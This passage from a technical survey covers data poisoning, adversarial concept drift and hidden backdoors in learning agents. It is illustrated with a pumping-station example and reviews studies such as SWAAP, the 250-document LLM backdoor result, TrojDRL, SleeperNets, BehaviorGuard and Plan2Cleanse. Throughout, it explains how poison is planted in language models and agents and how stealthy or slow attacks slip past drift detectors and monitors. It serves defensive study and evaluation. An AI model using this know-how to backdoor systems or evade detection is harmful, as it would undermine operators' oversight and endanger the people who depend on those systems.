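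Since screening can do more harm than the attack, the last step is to train two policies, one on the full log and one on the screened log, and test both under verified conditions. At the station, the test could simulate past storms whose levels someone confirmed at the gauge. If the two policies perform equally well, the removed rows made little difference to performance in those storms. If both are clearly worse than last week's policy, the operator can keep running that one while someone investigates.

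### Poisoned experience in a world model

Classifiers and regressions are simpler than agents, whose errors build up over many steps. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested screening on agents that plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. Their attack, SWAAP, introduces small errors into the world model that lead to bad plans. At the station, a world model trained on a false log might predict that the pump empties the basin faster than it does, and the agent would then start pumping too late.

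Most of the experiments used TD-MPC2, an agent that simulates 512 short action sequences and carries out the first action of the best one. The agent had learned its world model from a million clean transitions and then updated it on 5,000 new ones. The attacker could alter 500 of the new transitions (10%), changing the recorded next state but not the starting state, action or reward. This was a white-box attacker, which knew the world model's design, its parameters and how it would be updated, and could also collect clean data for comparison. The results are therefore close to a worst case.

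SWAAP first searches for a world model that is close to the true one but leads the agent to plan badly. It then chooses false records that move the update towards that model. It keeps each false record about as far from the truth as the clean model's predictions usually are, which makes the attack hard to detect.

On twelve simulated tasks, mostly walking robots and robot arms, the agents lost between 4% and 25% of their return, 13% on average. When the attacker aimed for a randomly distorted world model instead of a carefully chosen one, the average loss was 7%, though the random version did more damage on two tasks. About half of the harm therefore seems to come from the presence of false records rather than from the attacker's careful choice of world model.

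Hu and colleagues tried to detect or limit the attack at three points: before the update, during it and after it.

Before the update, they compared each new transition with the clean model's prediction and ran a CUSUM test on the errors along each trajectory. They report the results as AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used earlier for observation monitors. On Push, a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, the AUC was 0.864. With 50 poisoned and 50 clean trajectories, this means the poisoned trajectory had the higher score in 2,160 of the 2,500 poisoned-clean pairs, compared with an average of 1,250 for guessing.

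| Task and attack | AUC | Poisoned trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, aggressive | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Push, stealthy | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Humanoid-Walk, aggressive | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Humanoid-Walk, stealthy | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

The stealthy attacker put much more weight than the aggressive one on keeping the false records inconspicuous. Even against the aggressive attack on Push, the detector missed 60% of the poisoned trajectories. Against the stealthy attack, it performed at about chance level, although the samples are too small to rule out some ability. With 50 trajectories of each kind, the margin of error on an AUC near 0.5 is about ±0.11. Humanoid-Walk had only ten of each, which widens the margin to about ±0.26, so that row of the table shows very little.

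During the update, Hu and colleagues used a form of TRIM that discarded the 20% of transitions furthest from the clean model's predictions, but the poisoned agent performed worse with it. In one test on Humanoid-Walk, where a clean agent scores about 866, the poisoned agent scored 521 without TRIM and 183 with it. Scores varied a lot between episodes, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Hu and colleagues suspect that the false records led TRIM to discard genuine ones, much as in the regression example.

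After the update, Hu and colleagues measured how far the new world model's predictions were from what happened when the agent acted. This error was the clearest evidence of the attack. The relative error was higher than the original model's on all twelve tasks, by 9% on one and more than threefold on another. On Push, where the CUSUM test had failed, it rose from 0.080 to 0.171. Some of the increase may come from the update itself, because the original model had no new training. They consider this a late defence, since a deployed agent may do harm before anyone notices. But an operator could measure the error during a supervised trial, before deployment, and compare it with the error of a model updated on verified data. That comparison seems more promising than either of the earlier checks, provided that the reference model doesn't also learn from each week's log, which would let small errors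 build up over repeated retraining.

A much simpler check would expose the basic version of SWAAP. In a genuine sequence, the same state appears at the end of one transition and the start of the next. The basic attack changes only the first copy, so anyone who has the records in order can look for pairs that don't match. Hu and colleagues therefore built a version that changes both copies. With 5% of the transitions selected, it still reduced Humanoid-Walk's return from 868 to 784. Comparing the log row by row with a protected copy would catch both versions, if the attacker made the changes after that copy was written. Hu and colleagues also recommend provenance tracking and secure data collection.

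None of the defences had been adapted to SWAAP, and Hu and colleagues say that stronger or more specialized detectors might find it. There is little evidence on less informed attackers. In a preliminary test where the attacker used a different world model, returns fell by 18% to 19% on two tasks, but they varied between runs by more than that.

### A fixed number of documents

More clean data helped against SWAAP. With 500 altered transitions in both cases, enlarging the update from 5,000 transitions to 25,000 raised the poisoned agent's score on Humanoid-Walk from 521 to 679. More clean data did not protect language models in the 250-document experiments mentioned earlier, at least against a simple backdoor, although researchers had long expected large training sets to dilute a small amount of poison.

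Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. This backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which was 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's. The number of poisoned examples also decided whether attacks succeeded during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, even when the researchers increased the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

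This is a serious problem for filters that discard a fixed percentage of the data. Discarding the worst-scoring 1% of the largest dataset removes 2.6 billion tokens, about 6,000 times the volume of the poison. Nearly everything discarded is genuine, and the filter may still miss the 250 poisoned documents. TRIM would need an estimate of the poisoned share, which is so small that a reasonable guess could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. RONI would find no measurable harm from any single document.

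A better target for a filter is the number of poisoned documents it lets through. If an attack needs 100 to 250 poisoned documents to get through, a filter that catches 90% of them forces the attacker to plant 1,000 to 2,500, however large the dataset is. Certificates against poisoning, which are proven limits on an attack's effect, often use a count too.

Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data without filtering them, and long runs of random words should be among the easier things to filter out. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives the training that makes a model safe and helpful, or whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in certain situations, needs more documents. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, adds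 that the pattern may not hold for larger models, and that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into a training set.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it is to plant text in pretraining data through public comments under web pages. They simulated the process without posting anything. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, 72% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those got past the usual filters for language and quality. About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation.

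The filters provided this protection because they responded to the pages themselves, not because they detected the poison. Pages with ordinary comments got past them 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not regard as significantly different from the rate for pages with poisoned comments. Rewriting the text with a language model, which some developers do to improve quality, removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. Defences may fail even when the defender knows the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that work on the data alone, in some cases telling the defender exactly how the attack worked and what it was for, and concludes that poisoning can survive such defences.

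Later training may help more than filtering. When Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, ordinary instruction training left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters but under 15% in one with 709 million. Both models are very small, and a brand preference may fade more easily than a backdoor. Tracking provenance is another partial remedy. If a dataset's developers labelled each passage by its place on the page, they could leave out all comments, but they would also lose some genuine conversation from about one page in thirty.

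## Telling an attack from ordinary change

Screening compares new records with a reference the operator already trusts, which goes out of date as the agent's surroundings change. When new data stop matching the old, the operator should learn from them if the world has changed and reject them if someone has falsified them.

### Kinds of drift

Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, define concept drift as a change over time in the joint distribution of the inputs *x* and the outcome *y* that a model predicts from them. In virtual drift, only the distribution of the inputs changes. For example, a wet autumn brings more high water levels to the pumping station, but the pump works as before. In real drift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, as when a worn pump removes less water at the same setting.

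Drift also varies in speed. Sudden drift replaces one concept with another between one record and the next, for example when the utility installs a new pump. In gradual drift, both concepts occur for a while and the new one becomes more frequent. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe a gradual drift that lasts from time *t*₁ to time *t*₂. At time *t* in between, a record comes from the new concept with probability

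α = (*t* − *t*₁)/(*t*₂ − *t*₁).

A factory upstream would cause gradual drift if it tried a new discharge schedule one day a week, then two, then three. Incremental drift passes through intermediate concepts, as when an ageing sensor's error grows slightly every day. Old concepts can also return, as seasonal patterns do each year.

### Two standard drift detectors

Most drift detectors monitor how often a model is wrong. Suppose the station's operator counts an error whenever a reading is more than 2 cm from the predicted level. With 1 cm of sensor noise, about 4.6% of clean readings count as errors.

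The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, tracks *p*, the share of errors among the *t* readings so far, and its standard error σ = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*t*). It stores the values *p*_min and σ_min from the moment when *p* + σ was lowest. It then gives

a warning if *p* + σ ≥ *p*_min + 2σ_min,

a drift alarm if *p* + σ ≥ *p*_min + 3σ_min.

After a warning, the system starts saving recent records. After a drift alarm, it replaces the old model with one trained on those records.

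If the station's readings shift by 2 cm after 1,000 clean ones, the error rate jumps to 50%. DDM would give a warning after roughly 14 minutes and a drift alarm after 29. After 10,000 clean readings, the alarm would take about an hour and a half, because the new errors make up a smaller share of the total. RDDM, a later version with the same two thresholds, discards old records to avoid this delay.

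ADWIN (adaptive windowing), from 2007, keeps a window of recent errors and tries different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. It raises an alarm if the error rates of the two parts differ by more than

ε = √[(1/2*m*) ln(4*n*/δ)], with 1/*m* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁,

where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the lengths of the parts, *n* is their sum, and δ controls the rate of false alarms. With δ at 0.002, ADWIN would detect the 2 cm shift after about 37 minutes if 1,000 clean readings came before it, and after about 41 if 10,000 did. It then drops the older part of the window, so that its idea of normal matches the new data.

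Neither detector's alarm shows whether an attacker caused the change, because both detectors receive only a list of errors. If a worn pump and an attacker produce the same list, the alarm is the same. The usual response to an alarm also helps the attacker. After an attack on the sensor, DDM would save mostly false records, and ADWIN would drop the genuine readings.

*Online AutoML* (2026) uses EDDM, a relative of DDM that measures the gaps between errors, on poisoned data from networks of internet-connected devices. Only a very small fraction of EDDM's drift alarms coincided with poisoning, so an operator who treated every alarm as an attack would have been wrong nearly every time with this data.

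### Agents that change their own data

An agent's policy affects which situations the agent records. If Sunday's retraining teaches the station's agent to pump earlier, the basin will spend less time nearly full, and the average reading will fall even though nobody has tampered with the sensor. A detector that monitors raw readings would raise a false alarm. The operator can avoid this by monitoring how the level responds to each pump setting, since a new policy changes how often the agent uses a setting but not its effect.

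This works less well when several agents learn together. If a second agent controls a pump upstream and changes its policy, the same action at the station will have a different effect, even though the pipes and basins have not changed. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) looks for changes in such a setting by monitoring the return, the total reward in each episode.

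The researchers trained two simulated agents for 40,000 episodes. One agent sees the colour of a goal and sends a message, and the other reads the message and must move to the right landmark. At episode 20,000, the researchers changed either the landmarks' colours or the rule for which landmark earns a reward. Their detector, PPR, averages the last eight returns and measures how much this average has been varying. It then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of the ten latest values with that of earlier ones. They also applied the test to the averaged returns without the variability step, and to the raw returns. The table's figures are averages over three runs.

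| Input to the test | Delay after colour change | Delay after reward change | Alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variability of averaged returns (PPR) | 262 episodes | 251 episodes | 8 to 11 |
| Averaged returns | 52 episodes | 104 episodes | about 300 |
| Raw returns | Detected in 1 run of 3 | Detected in 1 run of 3 | 0 or 1 |

The averaged returns raised 300 alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67, so random alarms at that rate would have matched their delays, the shortest of any method, about as well. PPR raised a false alarm about once in 2,000 episodes, so its delays of around 250 episodes are probably not due to chance. But those delays depend heavily on PPR's settings. Averaging ten returns instead of eight raised its delay after the colour change from 262 episodes to 1,100.

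PPR raised about ten more alarms in the second half of training, after it had detected the change. Someone watching the whole run would have seen about 20 alarms, with no way to tell which one marked the change. Neither change was an attack, but an attacker who altered the agents' messages could have caused a similar drop in returns.

### Isolated poison and false concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk use the term "adversarial concept drift" for injected data that imitate drift or interfere with learning from real drift. The attacker may want to force an unnecessary update during a stable period, or may wait for a real change and inject records that contradict it, so that the model adapts slowly or not at all. False drift can also waste money, because operators often pay experts to label the records that seem newest.

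Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two forms of attack. In an instance-based attack, the attacker injects isolated poisoned records, such as ordinary records with the wrong label. These rarely cause a drift alarm, but they interfere with adaptation when real drift occurs. Outlier filters may remove them if there are only a few. In a concept-based attack, the poisoned records form a coherent false concept. At the station, for example, four hours of data could consistently show the pump removing a third less water than it should. No row would look odd next to its neighbours, so an outlier filter would probably pass them all, and a drift detector would report the change as pump wear.

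Their own detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress records and reconstruct them. It works as follows:

1. The network has one layer for a record's features, a hidden layer for the compressed version, and one for its label. It learns from batches of 25 to 100 records.
2. For each new record, the network reconstructs the features and the label from the hidden layer. The error is the square root of the summed squared differences between the record and its reconstruction.
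3. The detector averages the errors in each batch and fits a straight line to the recent averages. The slope shows whether reconstruction is getting worse.
4. A Granger causality test checks whether the trend up to one batch helps to predict the trend up to the next. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift.

Two additions are meant to keep poisoned data from corrupting the network. A robust version of gradient descent limits the influence of records whose loss is far from typical for the batch. The network also has a gate on each input feature and a model of what noise looks like, and it switches off features that appear corrupted.

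To measure the effect of poisoning, Korycki and Krawczyk define the relative loss of robustness at poisoning level *l* as

RLR = (M₀ − M*ₗ*)/M₀,

where M₀ is the performance on clean data and M*ₗ* the performance on poisoned data. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the loss is 0.25. By this formula, lower is better, but their results treat higher values as better. The published values are probably closer to the share of performance kept than to the share lost, and they are safer to use for ranking detectors than as exact measurements.

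The tests used 12 data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million records. The isolated-poison tests mislabeled 5% to 25% of the records, and the false-concept tests injected 10 to 100 blocks of 250 artificial records. The robust detector had the best score on every stream. Its average score was 0.82 for isolated poison and 0.75 for false concepts, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 for WSTD, the best-ranked of five standard detectors.

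They also tested the two additions separately, averaging over streams with all the labels and streams with only some of them:

| Version of the detector | Isolated poison | False concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Robust gradient only | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Gates and noise model only | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The robust gradient helped more against isolated records, and the gates helped more against false concepts. Without either addition, the network did about as well as the standard detectors, so learning a model of the data wasn't enough by itself. All of these scores measure the accuracy of the classifier that the detector controls, not how many false concepts set off an alarm or how many real drifts the detector missed.

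### When the attack is neither small nor brief

The robust detector depends on Korycki and Krawczyk's assumption that a real drift will become more and more common, while attacks come and go and make up a small share of the data. Their tests mostly satisfy this assumption, since even 100 false concepts of 250 records each total 25,000 records, at most 2.5% of a stream.

The share of false records within a batch can be much larger. A block of 250 false records fills at least one whole batch, and usually several in a row. If every record in a batch is false, the typical loss is that of a false record, so limiting unusual records does nothing. The model is protected because the block soon ends. At the station, 250 records take just over four hours. A detector that ignores every coherent change of that length would probably also ignore a three-hour storm. A sensor attack that went on for a month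 would look like a real change.

A patient attacker can imitate drift exactly. Early in a gradual drift, a small share of the records comes from a new concept, as it can in a small attack. If the attacker draws false records from a plausible new concept and raises their share according to the formula for α, the stream has the same distribution as a real gradual drift. As with a perfect illusory attack, no detector that uses only the stream can then tell the two apart. Attacks are often rarer than real changes, but an operator who relied on this to decide would adapt every time, even to an attack.

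### Slow poisoning of a detector that retrains

Operators often retrain a detector only on data that caused no alarm. This keeps out crude attacks, but each accepted batch can shift what the detector classifies as normal, allowing the next batch to contain a slightly larger error without raising an alarm.

Suppose the station's detector allows for an ageing sensor by keeping a baseline, the usual gap between the sensor's reading and the level calculated from the flow meters. It flags any reading more than 3 cm from the baseline. Every Sunday, the operator resets the baseline to the average gap of the week's accepted readings. An attacker controls the sensor's signal and wants the basin to look fuller than it is, so that the agent wastes electricity. In the first week, the attacker sets a fifth of the readings 2 cm above the baseline and leaves the rest scattered around it. The false readings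 stay within the 3 cm limit, so the detector accepts them and the baseline rises by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 cm. The next week, the attacker raises all the readings to match the new baseline and again sets a fifth of them 2 cm higher, which raises the baseline by another 0.4 cm.

Every step passes, however long the attack continues. If the attacker lowered the readings instead, the error would reach 15 cm after 38 weeks, enough to flood the street in an ordinary storm. To prevent this, the operator saves the original baseline, measured when an engineer checked the sensor against the wall gauge, as a fixed reference and allows the current baseline to move at most 3 cm from it. After seven weeks the baseline has moved 2.8 cm and still passes. In week 8 the shift reaches 3.2 cm and triggers the alarm. A CUSUM test on the gaps would force the attacker to take smaller steps, but the fixed reference would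 still reveal the attack once the total shift exceeded 3 cm.

The attack works only because the attacker can shift all the readings. If they controlled only a fifth, the genuine readings would pull the average back every week, and the baseline would level off at 0.5 cm. Calculating the baseline from several independent sensors therefore also helps.

### Two studies with opposite results

Two studies released in 2020 tested slow poisoning on data from a small water-treatment plant in Singapore, built for security research. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), released in February, reported that the detector resisted the poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), released in December 2020 and published the next year, reported successful poisoning.

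In both studies, the detector is a network that compresses and reconstructs sensor data, and it retrains only on data that caused no alarm. The attacker knows everything about the detector and falsifies the readings of one sensor, which go to both the controller and the detector. The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular attack later, without raising false alarms on normal data, and works toward this in steps small enough to avoid setting off an alarm.

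| | Kravchik and Shabtai (February) | Kravchik and colleagues (December) |
|---|---|---|
| Target attacks | Ten, as recorded at the plant | Seven, re-created by altering normal data |
| Size of the false readings | Most far outside the sensor's normal range | Changed by no more than the width of the normal range |
| Signals in the model | Two, sometimes four | Three or four |
| Result | Four succeeded, only at reduced size | All seven succeeded with short sequences, six with longer ones |

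In the February study, adding two related signals to the model stopped three of the four successful attacks, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the fourth. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that operators should include more signals. The December study weakens that advice, because it tested two of the same attacks with the same four signals that had stopped the poisoning in February, and this time the poisoning succeeded.

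The choice of target attacks probably explains most of the difference. In one recorded attack, the false reading reached 1.81 on a scale where normal readings run from 0 to 1, so the detector would have had to accept a value unlike anything in its training data. The other signals in these recordings also came from a plant under attack. In December, the researchers didn't know the sensors' true values during the recorded attacks, so they changed one sensor's values in normal data and left the other signals as they were. The resulting targets were closer to normal operation, so it was easier to make the detector accept them. In a real plant, however, a tank that filled because of a false reading would soon affect other measurements.

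On simple artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues found that an attacker with unlimited time could get almost any target accepted, although the poison often had to exceed the original training data. The exception came from the network's design, which limited its output to twice the normal range. Retraining could not change this limit, which serves the same purpose as the station's fixed reference.

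The two studies suggest that retraining on accepted data protects fairly well against large, implausible attacks but offers little protection against moderate ones by a patient attacker. An attacker with less knowledge would probably find such attacks harder. Neither study ran on a working plant, where normal changes might undo some of the poisoning.

The December study also tested three defences. Lowering the alarm threshold forced the attacker to use more poison and often stopped the attack. On this plant's data, the threshold could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 with no false alarms, but many plants are less regular. Having the network process longer sequences of readings also helped, and its F1 score for detecting attacks fell only from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. The researchers then ran two detectors in parallel on artificial signals, one with short sequences and one with longer ones.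 One attack that needed 8 and 5 poisoned samples against the separate detectors needed 62 against the pair. All three defences can delay an attack, but someone still has to find it in that time.

### Changes that an average can hide

Slow poisoning can have sudden effects. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) further trained language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on repeated statements about 52 facts, varying the share of statements that were false, such as one naming Marseille as the capital of France. The models gave the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases when 10% of the statements were false, 27% to 33% when 50% were false, and more than 55% when 90% or more were false.

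The answers often stayed the same for a long stretch of training, then switched quickly. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so a monitor looking for growing uncertainty would have missed the switch. The models got worse at common-sense reasoning, but their scores on alignment tests, which measure qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, stayed about the same. A drift detector that averages over many tasks could easily miss such a narrow change. Asking a fixed list of questions with verified answers after every update would catch it for the facts on the list. The experiment is harsher than most real updates, because the training text contained only statements about these facts.

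### Adapting or holding back

The operator often can't tell from the data who caused a change, so they need other evidence, or time for it to arrive. They can get it in three practical ways, each of which has a drawback when the change is genuine.

| Choice | At the station | Cost when the change is real |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted reference | Compare the baseline with the wall gauge every week | Alarms continue until someone approves a new reference |
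| Delayed adaptation | Keep each week's log for four weeks before training on it | The agent runs an outdated policy for four more weeks |
| Outside confirmation | Send an engineer before retraining | A visit for every alarm |

A trusted reference is the cheapest of these and the only one that catches slow poisoning directly. In the earlier example, a gauge read to the nearest centimetre would have shown a 2 cm discrepancy after about five weeks, three weeks before the fixed limit raised its alarm. The reference can become outdated, for example after a new sensor is installed, and the operator should then set a new one from the gauge, not from the sensor's own readings.

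Delaying adaptation helps only if evidence arrives during the delay. A power bill or a complaint about a flooded street might expose last month's false readings. Otherwise, the agent still trains on the false log four weeks later.

Outside confirmation means checking the cause of a change. If the data suggest that the pump has lost a third of its power, an engineer can measure the flow at the outlet or look at the pump. Maintenance records may be enough if they show that someone replaced a part that morning. Other systems can take much more work to check. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026), human analysts usually inspect the 500 most unusual files each month, which is 8% of the files in one dataset and 12% in the other. An attacker who injects strange but harmless files could use up much of the analysts' time.

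Checking only the labels won't catch all poisoned files, because a harmless program with a planted pattern is correctly labelled as harmless. Yang and colleagues assume that the analysts label every training file correctly, and poison still gets in. In some of their tests, however, adding poisoned files made attacks on the drift detector less successful, because the retrained detector treated files with the planted pattern as more unusual.

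How long to hold back depends on how likely an attack is and on what each mistake costs. Let *q* be the probability that an alarm comes from an attack, L the loss from learning the attacker's data, and *c* the weekly cost of not adapting to a real change. If waiting *w* weeks would expose an attack, it is worthwhile as long as

*q*L > (1 − *q*)*cw*.

Suppose the station has four real changes a year and one attack in ten years, so one alarm in 41 comes from an attack. If learning from an attack would cost $50,000 and an outdated policy wastes $200 of electricity a week, waiting up to about six weeks has a lower expected cost than learning immediately. If an engineer can check within a day, the expected cost of waiting falls to about $28, plus the price of the visit.

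Suppose the outlet really is partly blocked, so that keeping the old policy is dangerous and delay costs $10,000 a week in flood risk. The limit then falls to 21 hours. Until the engineer arrives, the operator could run the pump earlier than either policy recommends. This wastes some electricity, but it protects the street from flooding if the blockage is real and keeps the suspicious data out of training.

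## Examining a trained policy for a hidden trigger

Withholding data from training does not help once a policy has learned from them, and an operator who buys a trained policy may never see the data. Suppose the utility that runs the pumping station has bought its policy from a supplier. The utility can run the policy, perhaps in a simulator of the basin, and wants to know whether the policy contains a backdoor that some trigger would activate.

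### Why a good score proves little

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in agents that learned to play six Atari games. The trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in a corner of the screen. In poisoned frames, the attacker gave the agent a reward of +1 for a chosen action and −1 for any other. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025%, was enough to make the agents take the chosen action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was on screen. In Breakout, one backdoored agent lost a life after an average of 24 frames with the patch. Without it, the agent lasted 660 frames, about as long as a normal agent.

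Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) explain in *SleeperNets* why the score stays normal. Their attacker waits until a training episode is over, then alters a few of its observations and rewards. The false rewards offset each other, so the agent's response to the trigger doesn't affect what it earns the rest of the time. They prove that if the trigger never occurs naturally, the best policy for the poisoned task always responds to the trigger as the attacker intended and is also the best policy for the clean task. Better training therefore doesn't remove the backdoor. In six tasks, including simulated driving and Bitcoin trading, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, and the agents earned at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return on average. The attacker poisoned less than 0.05% of the training data, and only 0.001% in Breakout. As with the 250 documents that were enough for language models, a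 small share of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Testing the policy for longer may still miss a hidden trigger. Suppose the station's policy receives the last three readings, each to a hundredth of a centimetre, and the trigger is one exact set of three values. With 1 cm of sensor noise, each reading has at most a 0.4% chance of matching the trigger's value, so all three match by chance at most once in about 30 years. A test on every storm of the past decade would probably not include the trigger.

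### Backdoors from outside training

An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the training data. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes two such attacks. One hides in the rollout buffer, the software component that stores an agent's recent experience for training, and gives the backdoor to every policy trained through it, even one that the operator retrains from scratch as a precaution. The other edits the weights of a finished policy and uses no training data, so screening the logged data would not detect it.

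In six Atari games, agents with edited weights took the attacker's action at least 99% of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, they kept 85% to 100% of a clean agent's score. The buffer attack was less reliable, with success rates from 23% to 100%. Vyas and colleagues also tried two defences, BIRD and SHINE, which reconstruct a trigger and then retrain the policy to ignore it. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, both defences restored a TrojDRL agent's score to 20 or more, but left the agent with edited weights at about −20.

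If the supplier is honest, a user can easily check for edited weights by comparing a hash of the downloaded file with one the supplier has published. Vyas and colleagues recommend such integrity checks and records of where each model came from. Retraining should also use a fresh copy of the training software from a different source. Neither step helps if the supplier planted the backdoor.

### Watching the agent's actions

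Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, make no attempt to find the trigger. They noticed that planting a backdoor tends to shift a policy's action probabilities, even while the trigger is absent. Their drift score for time step *t* is

BDSₜ = ½ Σₖ [(*p*ₜₖ − μₖ)/σₖ]²,

where *p*ₜₖ is the probability that the policy gives to action *k*, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. Suppose the station's policy chooses among three pump speeds, with average probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.08 and 0.05. If the probabilities in one minute are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the score is ½(4 + 0 + 16) = 10. The clean average is 1.5.

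To judge a whole run, BehaviorGuard standardizes and combines two figures, the average drift score and the share of steps whose scores are rare in clean runs. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the combined score in clean runs, so about 5% of clean runs raise a false alarm.

On four Atari games, the AUC was above 0.90. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.90 would mean detecting only about 57% of backdoored runs at a 5% false-alarm rate. If one policy in 100 had a backdoor, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

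BehaviorGuard can also intervene while the agent runs. When the drift score stays too high for five steps in a row, it replaces the agent's action half the time with the most common action at that point in clean runs. In Breakout, this raised a triggered agent's score from 33 to 518, compared with 445 for the same agent without a trigger. In Seaquest, the score rose from 141 to 1,656, almost its normal level. The intervention didn't reduce performance without a trigger.

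The method would need changes before the station could use it. It uses one average per action for all situations, so a storm that makes a clean policy pump at full speed would look like drift. It also chooses the replacement action by time, not water level, and the usual action at three in the morning is a bad choice in a storm. The direction of the drift also varies. In games against an opponent, a backdoor made the drift scores less spread out than normal, and Yu and colleagues had to design a separate version for that case. They haven't yet tested attackers who train the backdoor to keep drift low.

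### Searching for the trigger

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) treats the search for a hidden trigger as a game against the policy. The searcher chooses the inputs and gains whatever reward the agent loses. It plans its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go.

The search takes place in a simulator. From a starting state *s*, the program tries an input *a*, such as a movement by an opponent or a patch on the screen. It simulates the policy's response, tries a further input in the new state *s′*, and so on for a short sequence. It then updates its estimate of how much damage each input can lead to:

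Q(*s*, *a*) ← −*r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*),

where *r* is the agent's reward, γ the discount factor, and the maximum covers the inputs tried so far in *s′*. An input that does nothing by itself still gets a high value if a harmful sequence starts with it.

The next attempt uses these values. With a fixed probability, the program picks an input at random to keep exploring. Otherwise, it picks an input closer to the best one so far than to any other it has tried. At the end, it replays the most damaging sequences and keeps those that reliably make the agent fail.

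The table shows how often a search found at least one working trigger. Chen and colleagues ran each method 500 times, with up to 1,000 episodes per search. PolicyCleanse, an earlier method, trains a second agent to provoke failures.

| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between two-legged robots | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Race between four-legged robots | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
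| Mobile network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger works fairly often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The search found no triggers in clean policies. This check is important because almost any agent will fail if its inputs are bad enough. At the station, every policy would flood the street if the readings were 20 cm too low for long enough, so a search without limits would report a trigger even in a clean policy. The operator would have to restrict the search to brief sequences that a clean policy should withstand. The search might still miss a backdoor that only wastes a little electricity, because the agent's loss of reward would be too small to detect.

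Planning builds on partial success, but some triggers give no sign of it. If the station's policy behaves normally until it has received three exact readings, guessing the first two correctly doesn't change its behavior, so the search can't tell that it is getting closer. There are about 600 possible values within 3 cm of the true level, or 216 million sets of three. A simulator that tried 10,000 sets a second would need six hours to try them all. With four readings it would need 150 days, and with five nearly 250 years. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss rare triggers, and suggest repeating it with different random seeds.

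Searching for a trigger is easier when the backdoor always produces the same action. Kiourti and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small change to the input that pushes a model towards one answer. It found a patch close to the real trigger when the backdoor forced one action, but failed when the backdoor made the agent act at random.

Once Plan2Cleanse has found a trigger, it can check for similar inputs and plan a new action whenever one appears. This raised the two-legged robot's win rate under attack from 35% to 53%. A clean robot won 47%, so some of the gain must come from the extra planning rather than from disabling the backdoor. The four-legged robot won 31% of its races with Plan2Cleanse and 40% with PolicyCleanse.

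The evidence on SHINE is mixed. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it restored the agent's performance in Breakout slightly better than BehaviorGuard did, but took almost seven hours, compared with 35 minutes for BehaviorGuard. Chen and colleagues couldn't reproduce SHINE's published results, even with the official code and advice from its first author.

### Activations and safe subspaces

An inspector who has the policy's weights can also study its activations, the numbers that units inside the neural network produce as it computes an action. Activation clustering groups training examples by their activations. It assumes that triggered and ordinary examples lead to the same action for different reasons and therefore form separate groups.

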